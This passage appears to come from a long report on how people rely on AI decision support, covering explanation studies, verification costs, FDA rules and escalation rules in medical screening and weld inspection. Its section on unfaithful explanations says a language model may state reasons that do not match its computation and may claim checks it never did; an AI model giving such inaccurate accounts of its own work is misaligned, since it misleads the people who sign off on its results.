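| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With highlighted regions | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar past cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when the AI was wrong, and the loss was 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain for every display. This is what one would expect if explanations mainly made people follow the AI more often. If an explanation helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones, the gain would grow and the loss would shrink.

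Written reasons still produced the best overall accuracy, because the AI was right so often. Compared with showing the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong, so they improve overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. A company that compared only the overall figures would choose written reasons, although they made users worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

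When the AI was right, people relied on written explanations more than on highlights or similar cases, and the difference was clearest for explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. Zewe adds in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, and the written explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. Asymmetry is a standard sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles are asymmetrical too. A reader who confirmed the asymmetry in the picture could become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

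The study also included 153 primary care doctors, who had to name the skin disease in a photograph. Their accuracy did not drop when the AI was wrong, even when it gave written reasons. Orson Xu, who led the study, told MIT News that a doctor already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against their own training. The doctors benefited most from the prediction alone and least from written reasons.

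This result is weaker evidence of resistance than it appears. Without AI, the doctors' first choice of diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, because the task covered dozens of conditions and they could type in any disease. A wrong suggestion lowers accuracy only when it replaces a correct answer, so it could not lower the doctors' accuracy by much. The lay people started at 70% on an easier task, so their accuracy could fall much further. The 320 medical students are a fairer comparison because they did the same task as the doctors. Columbia DBMI reports that the students deferred more to wrong advice, so clinical experience probably does help.

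The doctors' resistance also weakened when they saw the AI's result first (the order effect mentioned earlier), particularly if it came with written reasons. The researchers have become more cautious about this effect. In the 2025 preprint, they stated that showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes when the suggestion was wrong. In the abstract of the published version, on Stanford University's *All Publications* page, they say that showing it first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

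### Explanations chosen to offset trust

If supporting reasons make people follow the AI more often, they should help when someone trusts it too little, and counter-arguments should help when someone trusts it too much. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing written cases, mostly using simulated advice. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

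Trust had a large effect when a doctor and the AI disagreed. Doctors with high trust switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

The adaptive version showed three or four sentences supporting the AI's answer when a trust rating was below 5, and one or two reasons it might be wrong when the rating was above 8. Total inappropriate reliance was the share of wrong answers people accepted plus the share of right ones they rejected. Supporting reasons cut this total by 9% to 38% when trust was low, depending on the task, and counter-arguments cut it by 19% to 36% when trust was high. The much-quoted 38% is therefore the best result at low-trust moments. The largest gains from supporting reasons were among lay people using an overconfident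 AI.

Showing the same explanations every time worked less well. Constant supporting reasons lowered the doctors' accuracy, and with the overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-arguments than with no explanation. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people look less closely at counter-arguments they always see. In a separate test on science questions, making people with high trust wait ten seconds before answering also reduced over-reliance, so counter-arguments may work partly by slowing people down.

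This would be hard to copy in a workplace. The participants learned the right answer within seconds and reported their trust after every problem. When the researchers instead estimated trust from people's past interactions, the best of five methods had a correlation of only 0.51 with reported trust. An engineer who has seen hundreds of acceptances and no leaks may also have consistently high trust. The system would then show a counter-argument for almost every weld, much like the constant version, which worked less well. The groups were also small, with 20 doctors for each version.

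A more radical option is to give arguments for and against each possible answer without recommending one. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, contrast this approach, called *evaluative AI*, with the usual "recommend and defend". They argue that a person who starts from a recommendation has to reason backwards from it. Asking for the person's own judgement first only partly solves this, they argue, because the person must still make sense of a separate analysis afterwards. They did not test these claims. For the engineer, evaluative AI would replace "Weld 114: accept" with the evidence for and against accepting the weld, which would take longer to read for two hundred welds.

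### Why stated reasons may not be the model's reasons

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) treats faithfulness as essential in fields such as medicine, but Fok and Weld consider it largely irrelevant to a single decision. They point out that people often reach an answer quickly and justify it afterwards, and that the justification can still help someone else check the answer.

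A language model's stated reasons can easily be unfaithful, meaning they don't describe the computation that produced its answer. If the model has answered "accept" and someone asks why, it generates text that is likely to follow, and a plausible argument for accepting is very likely. Nothing in this process requires the argument to match the computation behind the answer. If the model gives its reasons first, they can influence the answer, but the answer can still depend on something in the input that the reasons don't mention.

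In the skin study, one network classified the photograph, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, then wrote the reasons for the diagnosis. Those reasons could not have described how the classifier reached its result, because a different model wrote them. When the classifier was wrong, GPT-4V's explanation supported the wrong answer.

Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments show that a good argument for an answer is little evidence that the answer is correct. They had GPT-4o write a supporting explanation for every possible answer to each question, including the wrong ones. In a later test with a smaller model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, they generated ten answers to each question, each with its own reasoning, and displayed the most common answer. Users with low trust saw one of the arguments for that answer, while users with high trust saw an argument for the other answer if any of the ten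 runs had produced one. No single argument could show that the displayed answer had been chosen by a vote among the ten runs.

An explanation's faithfulness matters when someone wants to know how the software will behave on other cases. Suppose the weld software accepted weld 114 mainly because this contractor's earlier welds were nearly all sound, but the language model's explanation is that the only flaw is 2 mm deep, within the 3 mm limit. The engineer can confirm the depth from the scan, so the explanation is useful for this weld. But the software might also have accepted a 6 mm flaw, and an engineer who concluded that it enforces the depth limit would trust it too much on the next vessel. An auditor could test this by changing the depth in the input to 6 mm and rerunning the software, but the engineer can't do that for two hundred welds in an afternoon.

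When deciding whether to sign, the engineer should therefore separate statements about the weld from statements about the software's own work. The engineer can check "The flaw is 2 mm deep" against the scan, but would need a processing log to check "The analysis covered the full length of the seam." A language model can produce the second statement whether or not it is true, so without a log the engineer has no good reason to rely on it.

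Written reasons could also undermine the proposal that doctors record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, because doctors could paste the software's explanation into the record. If the engineer did the same, the certificate would contain a reason that nobody had checked. A stated reason is grounds for signing only once the engineer has confirmed that it is true and enough to justify the result. The flaw in weld 114 may well be shallow, but that doesn't justify accepting the seam when half of it hasn't been scanned.

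## Access to the underlying evidence and the cost of checking it

The engineer has to look at the scan to confirm that the flaw in weld 114 is shallow. The time and effort this takes is the *verification cost*, which depends largely on where the evidence is. Every scan is on the contractor's server, so in principle the engineer already has full access. The table compares this arrangement with two that keep the scans closer to the engineer, using invented times for the second and third.

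| Where the evidence is | What the engineer does | Time per weld | Time for 200 welds |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the contractor's server | Logs in, finds the file and reads the scan | 10 minutes | 33 hours |
| One click away | Opens the scan from the result and reads it | 7 minutes | 23 hours |
| Beside the claim | Looks at the echo displayed next to "2 mm deep" | 30 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes |

The last arrangement is so fast partly because it checks less. The echo confirms the depth of one flaw, but like any check of a stated claim, it can't show what the result left out.

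### Evidence one click away

People often don't open linked evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) in which a language model's answers came with links to sources. Participants clicked on at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time. They still accepted fewer wrong answers when the model listed sources, perhaps because the researchers had chosen reliable ones. Outside an experiment, an unopened link is weaker support for an answer because language models sometimes invent references.

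Warren and colleagues put the evidence in the same window as the AI's result. They asked 208 people recruited online to assess eight claims, one of which was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict of true or false and stated its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click on two boxes to read the short passages the model had used. They then had five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's certainty or doubt, and the third saw neither.

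The researchers originally used a different task. In early trials with three people, they asked whether each claim was true and set no time limit. The participants often read the evidence and ignored the AI. When evidence is this short, the AI's result may add little for a reader who has time to read it.

In the main experiment, 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened neither. The higher rate doesn't prove that a shorter path to the evidence caused it, because the tasks also differed. Fact-checkers may expect to have to read sources.

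Participants followed the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The certainty figure could not have helped them tell the difference, because the AI was right on exactly half of the high-certainty claims and half of the low-certainty ones. Written reasons made no significant difference either. The group without them followed 36% of the wrong verdicts, and the other two groups followed 32% and 39%. The remaining explanations are the passages and the participants' own knowledge. Participants said they had used the passages in 68% of decisions and their own knowledge in 20%, so the passages probably helped more. This evidence is indirect, because every group could open the passages.

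In an exploratory analysis of the same data, Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reports that participants agreed with the AI in 50% of the decisions for which they said they used the evidence and in 64% of the others. The analysis doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Half of the verdicts in this experiment were wrong, so extra doubt was often justified. With a tool that is right 98% of the time, a 14-point drop in agreement across all results would fall almost entirely on correct ones. Doubt may also have led participants to use the evidence, since those who trusted the AI less tended to use the evidence more.

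Written reasons made participants less likely to open every passage: 55% and 57% did so in the groups that saw reasons, compared with 83% without them. The reasons quoted the passages, so many readers may have felt that they had seen enough. But a quotation can mislead out of context. In the windmill case, one of the reasons for the model's doubt quoted the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" as agreeing with the claim, but the words came from a headline stating that a professor had *not* said this. Another reason quoted more of the headline, so a careful reader could have noticed the problem.

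### When a check is worth its cost

The earlier maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested that people accept some wrong answers because checking isn't worth the effort. A simple model shows when that is true. Let *p* be the probability that a result is wrong, *d* the probability that a check detects the error, *L* the loss if the error goes through, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

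*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose 2% of the weld results are wrong, reading the scan detects 60% of errors, and each undetected error causes a loss of 1,000. A check is then worth 0.02 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 12, so the engineer should do it if it costs 10. If better software halves the error rate to 1%, the check is worth only 6, and an engineer who weighs costs this way will stop checking.

| Results that are wrong | Value of a check | Engineer checks? | Errors left per 1,000 signed results | Loss from errors, per result | Cost of checking, per result | Total |
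|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 | Yes | 8 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| 1% | 6 | No | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 3 | No | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The software in the second row makes half as many errors as the software in the first, yet more errors reach the signed certificates. The signed results regain their earlier quality only when the software's error rate falls to 0.8%. The total cost still drops from 18 to 10 because the engineer no longer spends time on checks, so dropping the checks is reasonable if every cost and loss counts equally. However, the certificate reads the same as before, and the vessel's owner may still take the signature to mean that a qualified person examined the evidence for each weld.

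The calculation also depends on whose loss counts. An explosion would mainly harm the people who work near the vessel, but the engineer has to do the checking. If the engineer expects to suffer only a tenth of the loss, because few errors are traced back to the person who signed, a check at the 2% error rate is worth 1.2 to the engineer and 12 to everyone together. The engineer will skip it even though it is worth doing. An employer can narrow this gap by paying for the time, making scans quicker to open, or requiring checks, including random audits.

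People may also misjudge the other quantities. An engineer who rarely learns of missed cracks will probably set *p* too low. The chance of detection, *d*, differs between kinds of error. In the children's emergency department trial, doctors caught 82% of unsupported additions but only 27% of wrongly expanded abbreviations. With the same 2% error rate and loss of 1,000, looking for additions would be worth 16.4 and looking for wrong abbreviations 5.4. If each check cost 10, only the first would be worth doing. Listing every expanded abbreviation beside the original could lower the cost of the second check enough to make it worthwhile.

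With scores instead of flags, the engineer could apply the rule to each weld. A check is worth 24 on a weld with a 4% chance of a crack and 0.6 on one with a 0.1% chance.

The model leaves out the harm that reviewers can do by changing correct results, which would count against checking.

### An accurate flag that leads to worse decisions

*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies the same trade-off with a more general model, in which a perfectly rational person receives AI advice, decides how much further information to buy, and then acts. The paper distinguishes the quality of the final decision from its net value, which is the quality minus the cost of the information.

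In one example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Severely ill patients, who make up 10% of the total, gain 3 points from treatment, and low-risk patients, who make up 30%, gain 1 point. The other 60% should not be treated and lose 3 points if they are. Without AI, the doctor orders tests before deciding.

| | Quality of decisions, per patient | Cost of tests | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
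| No AI | 0.364 | 0.244 | 0.120 |
| AI flags every severe case | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |

The AI's flag identifies the severely ill patients perfectly. The doctor treats them, treats nobody else and orders no tests. Decision quality falls by 17.6%, even though the doctor makes no mistake in reasoning. Treating all the severely ill patients is worth only 0.3 points per patient on average, so some of the original quality must have come from low-risk patients whom the tests had also identified. The flag gives the doctor no reason to look for them. Similarly, an engineer could stop opening scans because software reliably finds dangerous cracks, and miss minor corrosion that the scans also show.

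The doctor is better off overall because the tests took more effort than they were worth. But a low-risk patient who misses out on treatment doesn't benefit from the effort the doctor saved. A hospital that measured only the doctor's time and the flag's accuracy would see both improve and might not notice the patient's loss.

Chen and colleagues prove that advice can't lower average decision quality when there are only two possible states, such as cracked and sound. The proof assumes that the cost of information depends on how much it reduces the person's uncertainty. The weld example also has two states, but quality can fall there because opening a scan costs 10 no matter how sure the engineer already is.

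More informative advice doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The paper shows that whenever some advice lowers quality, there is a way to make advice steadily more informative so that quality first falls and then rises. It falls at first because the advice discourages further investigation but isn't yet good enough to replace it. Making advice easier to interpret, as condensing a result to a flag does, can do similar harm. Someone who can absorb the advice at a glance may stop there, when they might have investigated for themselves if it had taken too much effort to work through.

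These are mathematical possibilities, and the paper doesn't estimate how often they occur. It recommends recording how AI advice changes follow-up tests, searches and record reviews, as well as final decisions. For the weld software, that would mean counting how many scans engineers opened before and after an upgrade.

### Judging before seeing the result

Even people who read all the evidence may reach a different judgement if they see the AI's output first. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 278 US adults who imagined buying four products for a friend. For each product, participants read the seller's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews. Half saw the summary before the reviews, and half saw it after. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. The researchers had edited the summaries to be clearly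 positive or negative, so some agreed with the reviews and others contradicted them.

The summary moved people's attitudes in its own direction by an estimated 0.89 points when it came before the reviews and 0.39 points when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and people sided more with the reviews when they conflicted with the summary.

Some of this is sensible, because people who have already read the reviews have less to learn from a summary than those who have read only the summary can learn from the reviews. But an ideal reader would end with the same opinion in either order. The reviews moved people about equally in both orders, so the summary probably had more influence on the final ratings when it came first.

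Participants often didn't notice how much the summaries had influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 16% of cases, but it had moved their ratings more than the reviews had in 27% to 28% of cases. A warning to distrust AI summaries may have little effect on people who believe they have already discounted them.

The experiment involved shoppers, not professionals, and there was no correct rating. It also made everyone read the reviews, whereas outside the laboratory many people who read a misleading summary will never see the evidence that might have changed their minds. Wang and colleagues cite research by Chapekis and Lieb (2025) suggesting that people who see an AI summary in search results are less likely to click on the links below it.

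One remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. This is one kind of *cognitive forcing function*, a design that interrupts quick acceptance and prompts people to think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 people. One asked for a decision before showing the AI's suggestion, another made people wait for the suggestion, and a third showed it only on request. The experiment compared these with two ordinary displays that gave the suggestion and an explanation together, and with no AI.

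The forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with the ordinary displays, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so those who most needed prompting may have gained least. A hospital that chose software based on its doctors' preferences could easily reject the version that made them catch more errors.

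A first judgement is useful only if it is based on evidence. An engineer who must enter "accept" or "reject" before seeing the software's answer is guessing unless they have opened the scan. But opening every scan first takes 33 hours for the 200 welds, so the software saves no reading time. The method is therefore easiest to justify where the professional examines the evidence anyway, as a radiologist does, or for a limited number of cases.

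Recording the first judgement also lets an organisation measure reliance as Guo and colleagues define it. Someone who follows the AI in the wrong cases may lack the motivation to examine the evidence, and Guo and colleagues suggest forcing functions or better incentives as possible remedies. For someone who misjudges the AI's general accuracy, they suggest providing the measured figure.

### The FDA's test of independent review

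US law gives access to evidence a formal role in medicine. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a clinician's decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the output of a heart monitor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
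- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

For independent review, the FDA's guidance on these conditions calls for a plain-language account of the software's purpose, the information it uses, how it reaches a recommendation, and the evidence that it works. The professional should also see the relevant facts about the patient and be told about any missing data. Software for urgent decisions generally fails the independent-review condition, because the professional wouldn't have time to review the basis for its recommendation.

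The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the revision, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software with a more condensed output can therefore avoid enforcement, provided that the professional can still review the basis for that output.

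A product can pass the test even if its users never open the supporting information, because the test concerns what the software allows a professional to do. Passing removes the software from the FDA's oversight as a device, so the law in effect relies on the professional's review instead of the regulator's. If the software becomes so accurate that checking no longer seems worth the effort, its recommendations may reach patients without either review. To see whether staff are checking, a hospital could log how often they open the basis for a recommendation, though opening it doesn't prove that they understood it.

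Radiology software can't use this exemption because it analyses images. Triage and notification software, one of the regulated categories, takes almost the opposite approach to evidence. The FDA created this category in 2018 when it authorised Viz.ai's ContaCT, which looks for signs of a blocked artery on brain scans and alerts a specialist. Software in this category can notify clinicians that a scan may need urgent attention, but it must not mark or highlight a location on the original image or remove any scan from the reading queue. Normal care continues in parallel, so the radiologist still has to read every scan.

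The permitted output is largely a notification, and it doesn't show the professional what the software detected. This would be a serious defect if someone had to decide on treatment from the alert alone, but it has an advantage when the alert is used to set the order of work. A mark could draw the radiologist's attention away from the rest of the image, as in the mammography studies, while an alert leaves the radiologist to search the whole image. The radiologist still knows that the software flagged the scan as urgent, so the reading isn't fully independent.

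The restriction also has drawbacks. If an alert is false, the radiologist can't dismiss it by glancing at a marked spot and has to read the scan. If the software misses an urgent case, the scan stays in the queue and someone will eventually read it, but the patient may wait longer than before, possibly too long, because other scans have moved ahead.

### Evidence too large or too technical to check

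Full access helps only if the signer can get through the evidence and understand it. A lawyer may receive a two-page summary of 100,000 documents with a working link to each one. The lawyer can feasibly check the cited documents, but would have to read the rest to find an important omission. In the weld model, if a check costs 100 instead of 10 and nothing else changes, it is worth doing only when more than one result in six is wrong. Few organisations would use software that bad, so the check would rarely be worth doing.

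Better search tools can reduce the work of checking when the signer knows what to look for. The engineer could ask for every scan in which the probe lost contact and open only those. Such a search wouldn't reveal a problem nobody had thought to look for, and it works only if the scanning equipment recorded the loss of contact correctly.

Lack of expertise affects the model differently, by reducing the chance of detection. Suppose the engineer understands pressure vessels but has no training in reading ultrasound. This engineer might have a 2% chance of noticing an error by opening the scan of weld 114. At a 2% error rate, the check would be worth 0.4, so it would hardly be worthwhile even with a one-click link. Seeing nothing they recognised as wrong might also reassure the engineer.

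People who can't judge evidence directly may look for other signs of quality. In the fact-checking experiment, the researchers removed the source names and told participants to assume the passages were reasonably reliable. Some participants tried to work out the sources from the language and format, and treated statistics as a sign of credibility. One wrote that they usually sided with the AI if the evidence had numbers from "respectable sources", although the screen showed no source names. More statistics in a technical report could increase such a reader's confidence without making errors easier to find.

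Faster access to all 200 scans is therefore of little use to the engineer without ultrasound training. The check would be better if a qualified ultrasound inspector read even a few of them.

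## Rules for sending cases to fuller review

An inspector who has time for only a few of the 200 scans needs a way to choose them. An *escalation rule* states in advance which cases go to a person for fuller or additional review. Some rules use the software's own uncertainty, while others are designed not to depend on it.

### Rules that use the software's score

A two-threshold rule divides the scores into three groups. Suppose the software accepts any weld with less than a 1% chance of a crack, rejects any weld above 20%, and sends everything in between to the inspector. Weld 114, at 4%, passed when the only threshold was 5%. With two thresholds it falls in the *uncertain band*, so the inspector opens the scan.

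Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, set their thresholds by trial and error on past cases. If *m*(*x*) is the score for case *x*, their rule defers to a person when

θ<sub>1</sub> ≤ *m*(*x*) ≤ θ<sub>2</sub>.

A computer tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the pair that makes the AI and the person together most accurate, while keeping the share of cases sent to people below a limit *r*. The researchers used photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, and the task was to say whether each one showed an animal. They chose to send 1% of the photographs to people, which they estimated would cut the human work from about 302 hours a month to at most three. The limit *r* is a staffing decision, so the width of the band between the thresholds depends partly on how many reviewers an organisation will pay for.

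With *abstention*, the model gives no result for some cases. It may abstain because its score is uncertain or because the input is faulty, such as a scan that covers only half the seam. A tool that abstains helps with fewer cases, as when researchers discarded the Epic sepsis model's early scores.

Both rules assume that a person will do better where the software is unsure, but a weld that is hard for the software may be just as hard for the inspector. Suppose that in part of the band the software is right 65% of the time and the inspector 60%. Sending those welds to the inspector makes the results slightly worse. (Neither figure is good enough for a certificate, so the sensible response is a new scan.)

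*Learned deferral* tries to avoid this mistake by training a second model to predict whether the person or the AI will do better. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, built such a system, called CoDoC, mostly at Google and DeepMind. It learns from past cases for which it has the AI's score *z*, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. Written out, its rule is to defer when

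λ *f*<sub>1</sub>(*z*) [*h*<sub>1</sub>(*z*) − *a*<sub>1</sub>(*z*)] + (1 − λ) *f*<sub>0</sub>(*z*) [*h*<sub>0</sub>(*z*) − *a*<sub>0</sub>(*z*)] > 0.

Subscript 1 refers to patients with the disease and 0 to those without it. In each group, *f* is how common the score *z* is, *h* is the chance that the clinician is right at that score, and *a* is 1 if the AI is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the sensitivity gained by deferring, and the second is the specificity gained. The weight λ sets how much each matters.

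Thresholds are hard to choose because positive cases are rare. CoDoC's training set for British mammograms had 12,169 cases but only 243 cancers. With so few cancers, many pairs of thresholds can fit past cases equally well but perform differently on new patients. Dvijotham and colleagues deal with this by smoothing the estimates across neighbouring scores.

### The errors that remain

Suppose the software reads 1,000 welds. Its confidence is high for 800 of them, and 1% of those readings are wrong. Its confidence is low for the other 200, and 20% of those readings are wrong. The inspector reviews only the low-confidence welds and catches 60% of the errors among them.

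| | Confident | Uncertain | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welds | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors before review | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Errors the inspector catches | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Errors left | 8 | 16 | 24 |

The rule catches about one error for every eight scans, whereas reviewing 200 welds at random would catch about six errors, or one for every 33 scans. Extending the review to the welds the AI was confident about would take 167 scans for each further error caught, which may not be worth the verification cost. The fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues likewise found it best to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about.

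Eight of the 24 remaining errors are in welds that nobody examined, so even a perfect inspector would remove only the other 16. To catch these eight, an organisation needs rules that send welds to review regardless of their score.

One such rule is to always send certain types of case to a person, such as nozzle joints, unfamiliar alloys or scans in which the probe lost contact. Suppose 50 of the 800 confident welds are nozzle joints, and they contain five of the eight errors. Reviewing those 50 would catch three of the five, or one error for every 17 scans reviewed. The rule works only for known weaknesses, and only if the records correctly identify which welds are nozzle joints.

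Under another rule, a second reader reviews the case when the first reader and the software disagree. The first reader has to judge every case without seeing the software's result, so the rule suits radiology, where someone reads each scan anyway. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score sent the case to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

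The rule fails when the person and the software make the same mistake. If an engineer misread 4% of welds whether or not the software read them correctly, about two of the software's 48 errors would pass without a disagreement. If the engineer misread a quarter of the welds that the software got wrong, 12 would pass. Shared mistakes seem likely, because in the Serengeti experiment, people who did not see the AI's answer were right on 66% of the photographs that the AI classified correctly, but on only 51% of those it got wrong.

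### Random audit and the rule of three

A random audit sends some confident cases to a person, however safe they look. It can find errors of a kind nobody predicted, but a small audit will rarely find many. If the 800 confident welds contain eight errors and the inspector opens 80 of the welds, the sample will contain 0.8 errors on average, and the inspector will find an average of about 0.5. In roughly six audits out of ten, the inspector will find none.

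An audit is therefore mainly useful for estimating the error rate. The calculation used earlier for accepted welds is called the *rule of three*. If an auditor checks *n* random cases and finds no errors, the true rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below 3/*n*. If 80 welds have no errors, the rate is probably below 3.75%, which could still mean 30 errors in the 800. To show that the rate is below 1%, the auditor needs 300 cases without an error.

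Even these figures assume that the auditor notices every error. If the auditor catches only 60%, a clean sample of 80 puts the limit at 6.25%, and showing a rate below 1% takes 500 cases. An organisation could collect these in seven batches of 80, as long as the software, scanner and mix of welds stay the same. If any of them changes, the earlier results may no longer apply.

### Simulations in breast screening

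Researchers have tested escalation rules most thoroughly in breast screening, where many programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a two-threshold rule on past German examinations. The AI passed mammograms that scored below the lower threshold as normal, and the radiologist read the rest without seeing the AI's classification. If the radiologist judged a mammogram normal but its score was above the upper threshold, the system would show a warning.

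The table gives results from two screening sites that had not supplied training data. The first column shows the share of cancers in the tuning data that scored above the lower threshold. A higher share means the researchers set that threshold more cautiously. The upper threshold is the same throughout.

| Cancers above the lower threshold | Examinations correctly passed as normal | Sensitivity | Specificity |
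|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| 98% | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| 97% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| One radiologist, no AI | None | 87.2% | 93.4% |

The AI alone had 84.6% sensitivity and 91.3% specificity, worse than the radiologist, but the two combined did better than either alone. A less cautious threshold saves more reading but lowers the number of cancers found.

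The study tested the rule under favourable conditions. The only cancers in the data were ones that screening had found, so the study couldn't measure how the rule handles cancers that both original readers missed. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every normal report and every warning. Vara, a company that employed several of the researchers, funded the work.

CoDoC's results also came from old records. In British screening data, it found as many cancers as two readers with arbitration, with 25% fewer false positives and 66% less work for clinicians. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives with three of five commercial AI systems. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral rule using the score could have significantly improved results with the other two. Google DeepMind (2023) described the work as exploring "hypothetical medical settings".

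Both simulations used opinions that clinicians had formed without any AI, and assumed that they would judge a deferred case in the same way.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial, tested an escalation rule on real patients. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI, which scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the women in the AI group had a single reader. That means about 110 readings for every 100 women instead of 200, which fits the 44% reduction in reading work that the trial found.

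The final results cover *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. Interval cancers are the best available test of whether a lighter review misses more cancers. These figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), except the detection rates, which come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

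| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The 12% fall could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. But the trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so.

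The higher sensitivity comes mostly from the additional cancers found at screening. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next round. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

MASAI is strong evidence for this arrangement, but it can't show how much the rule itself contributed, because the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, which may account for many of the additional cancers detected. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial supports using one reader instead of two for low-scoring cases. The weld rule is much more drastic because it removes the only reader.

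### What to tell the reviewer

When a case reaches a person, the display can show that the AI deferred, what it would have predicted, both, or neither. Bondi and colleagues tested all four options on 198 people recruited online. Each person judged 80 photographs on which the AI had deferred, and the AI's prediction was right for half of the photographs. The last two figures in the table are calculated from averages in the paper.

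| What people saw with the photograph | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| That the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | About 56% |
| Both | About 59% |

Knowing about the deferral helped. The researchers think people inferred the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not measure effort. Seeing the prediction did harm because people lost 8.7 points of accuracy when it was wrong and gained only 5.1 when it was right. They already tended to agree with the AI on the photographs it got right, so there were fewer mistakes for its advice to correct.

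This suggests that the software should show the inspector a message that it could not assess the weld, and hide its best guess at least until the inspector has read the scan. Bondi and colleagues warn that the specific result may not hold for other tasks or for experts.

A later experiment was less encouraging. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients in written cases. The patients had severe breathing problems, which could come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. The AI gave a separate score for each condition. In one group, the software withheld the wrong scores, along with a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" in their place. The table covers only the conditions whose scores the software would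 withhold.

| | Correct decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI's score shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI's score withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

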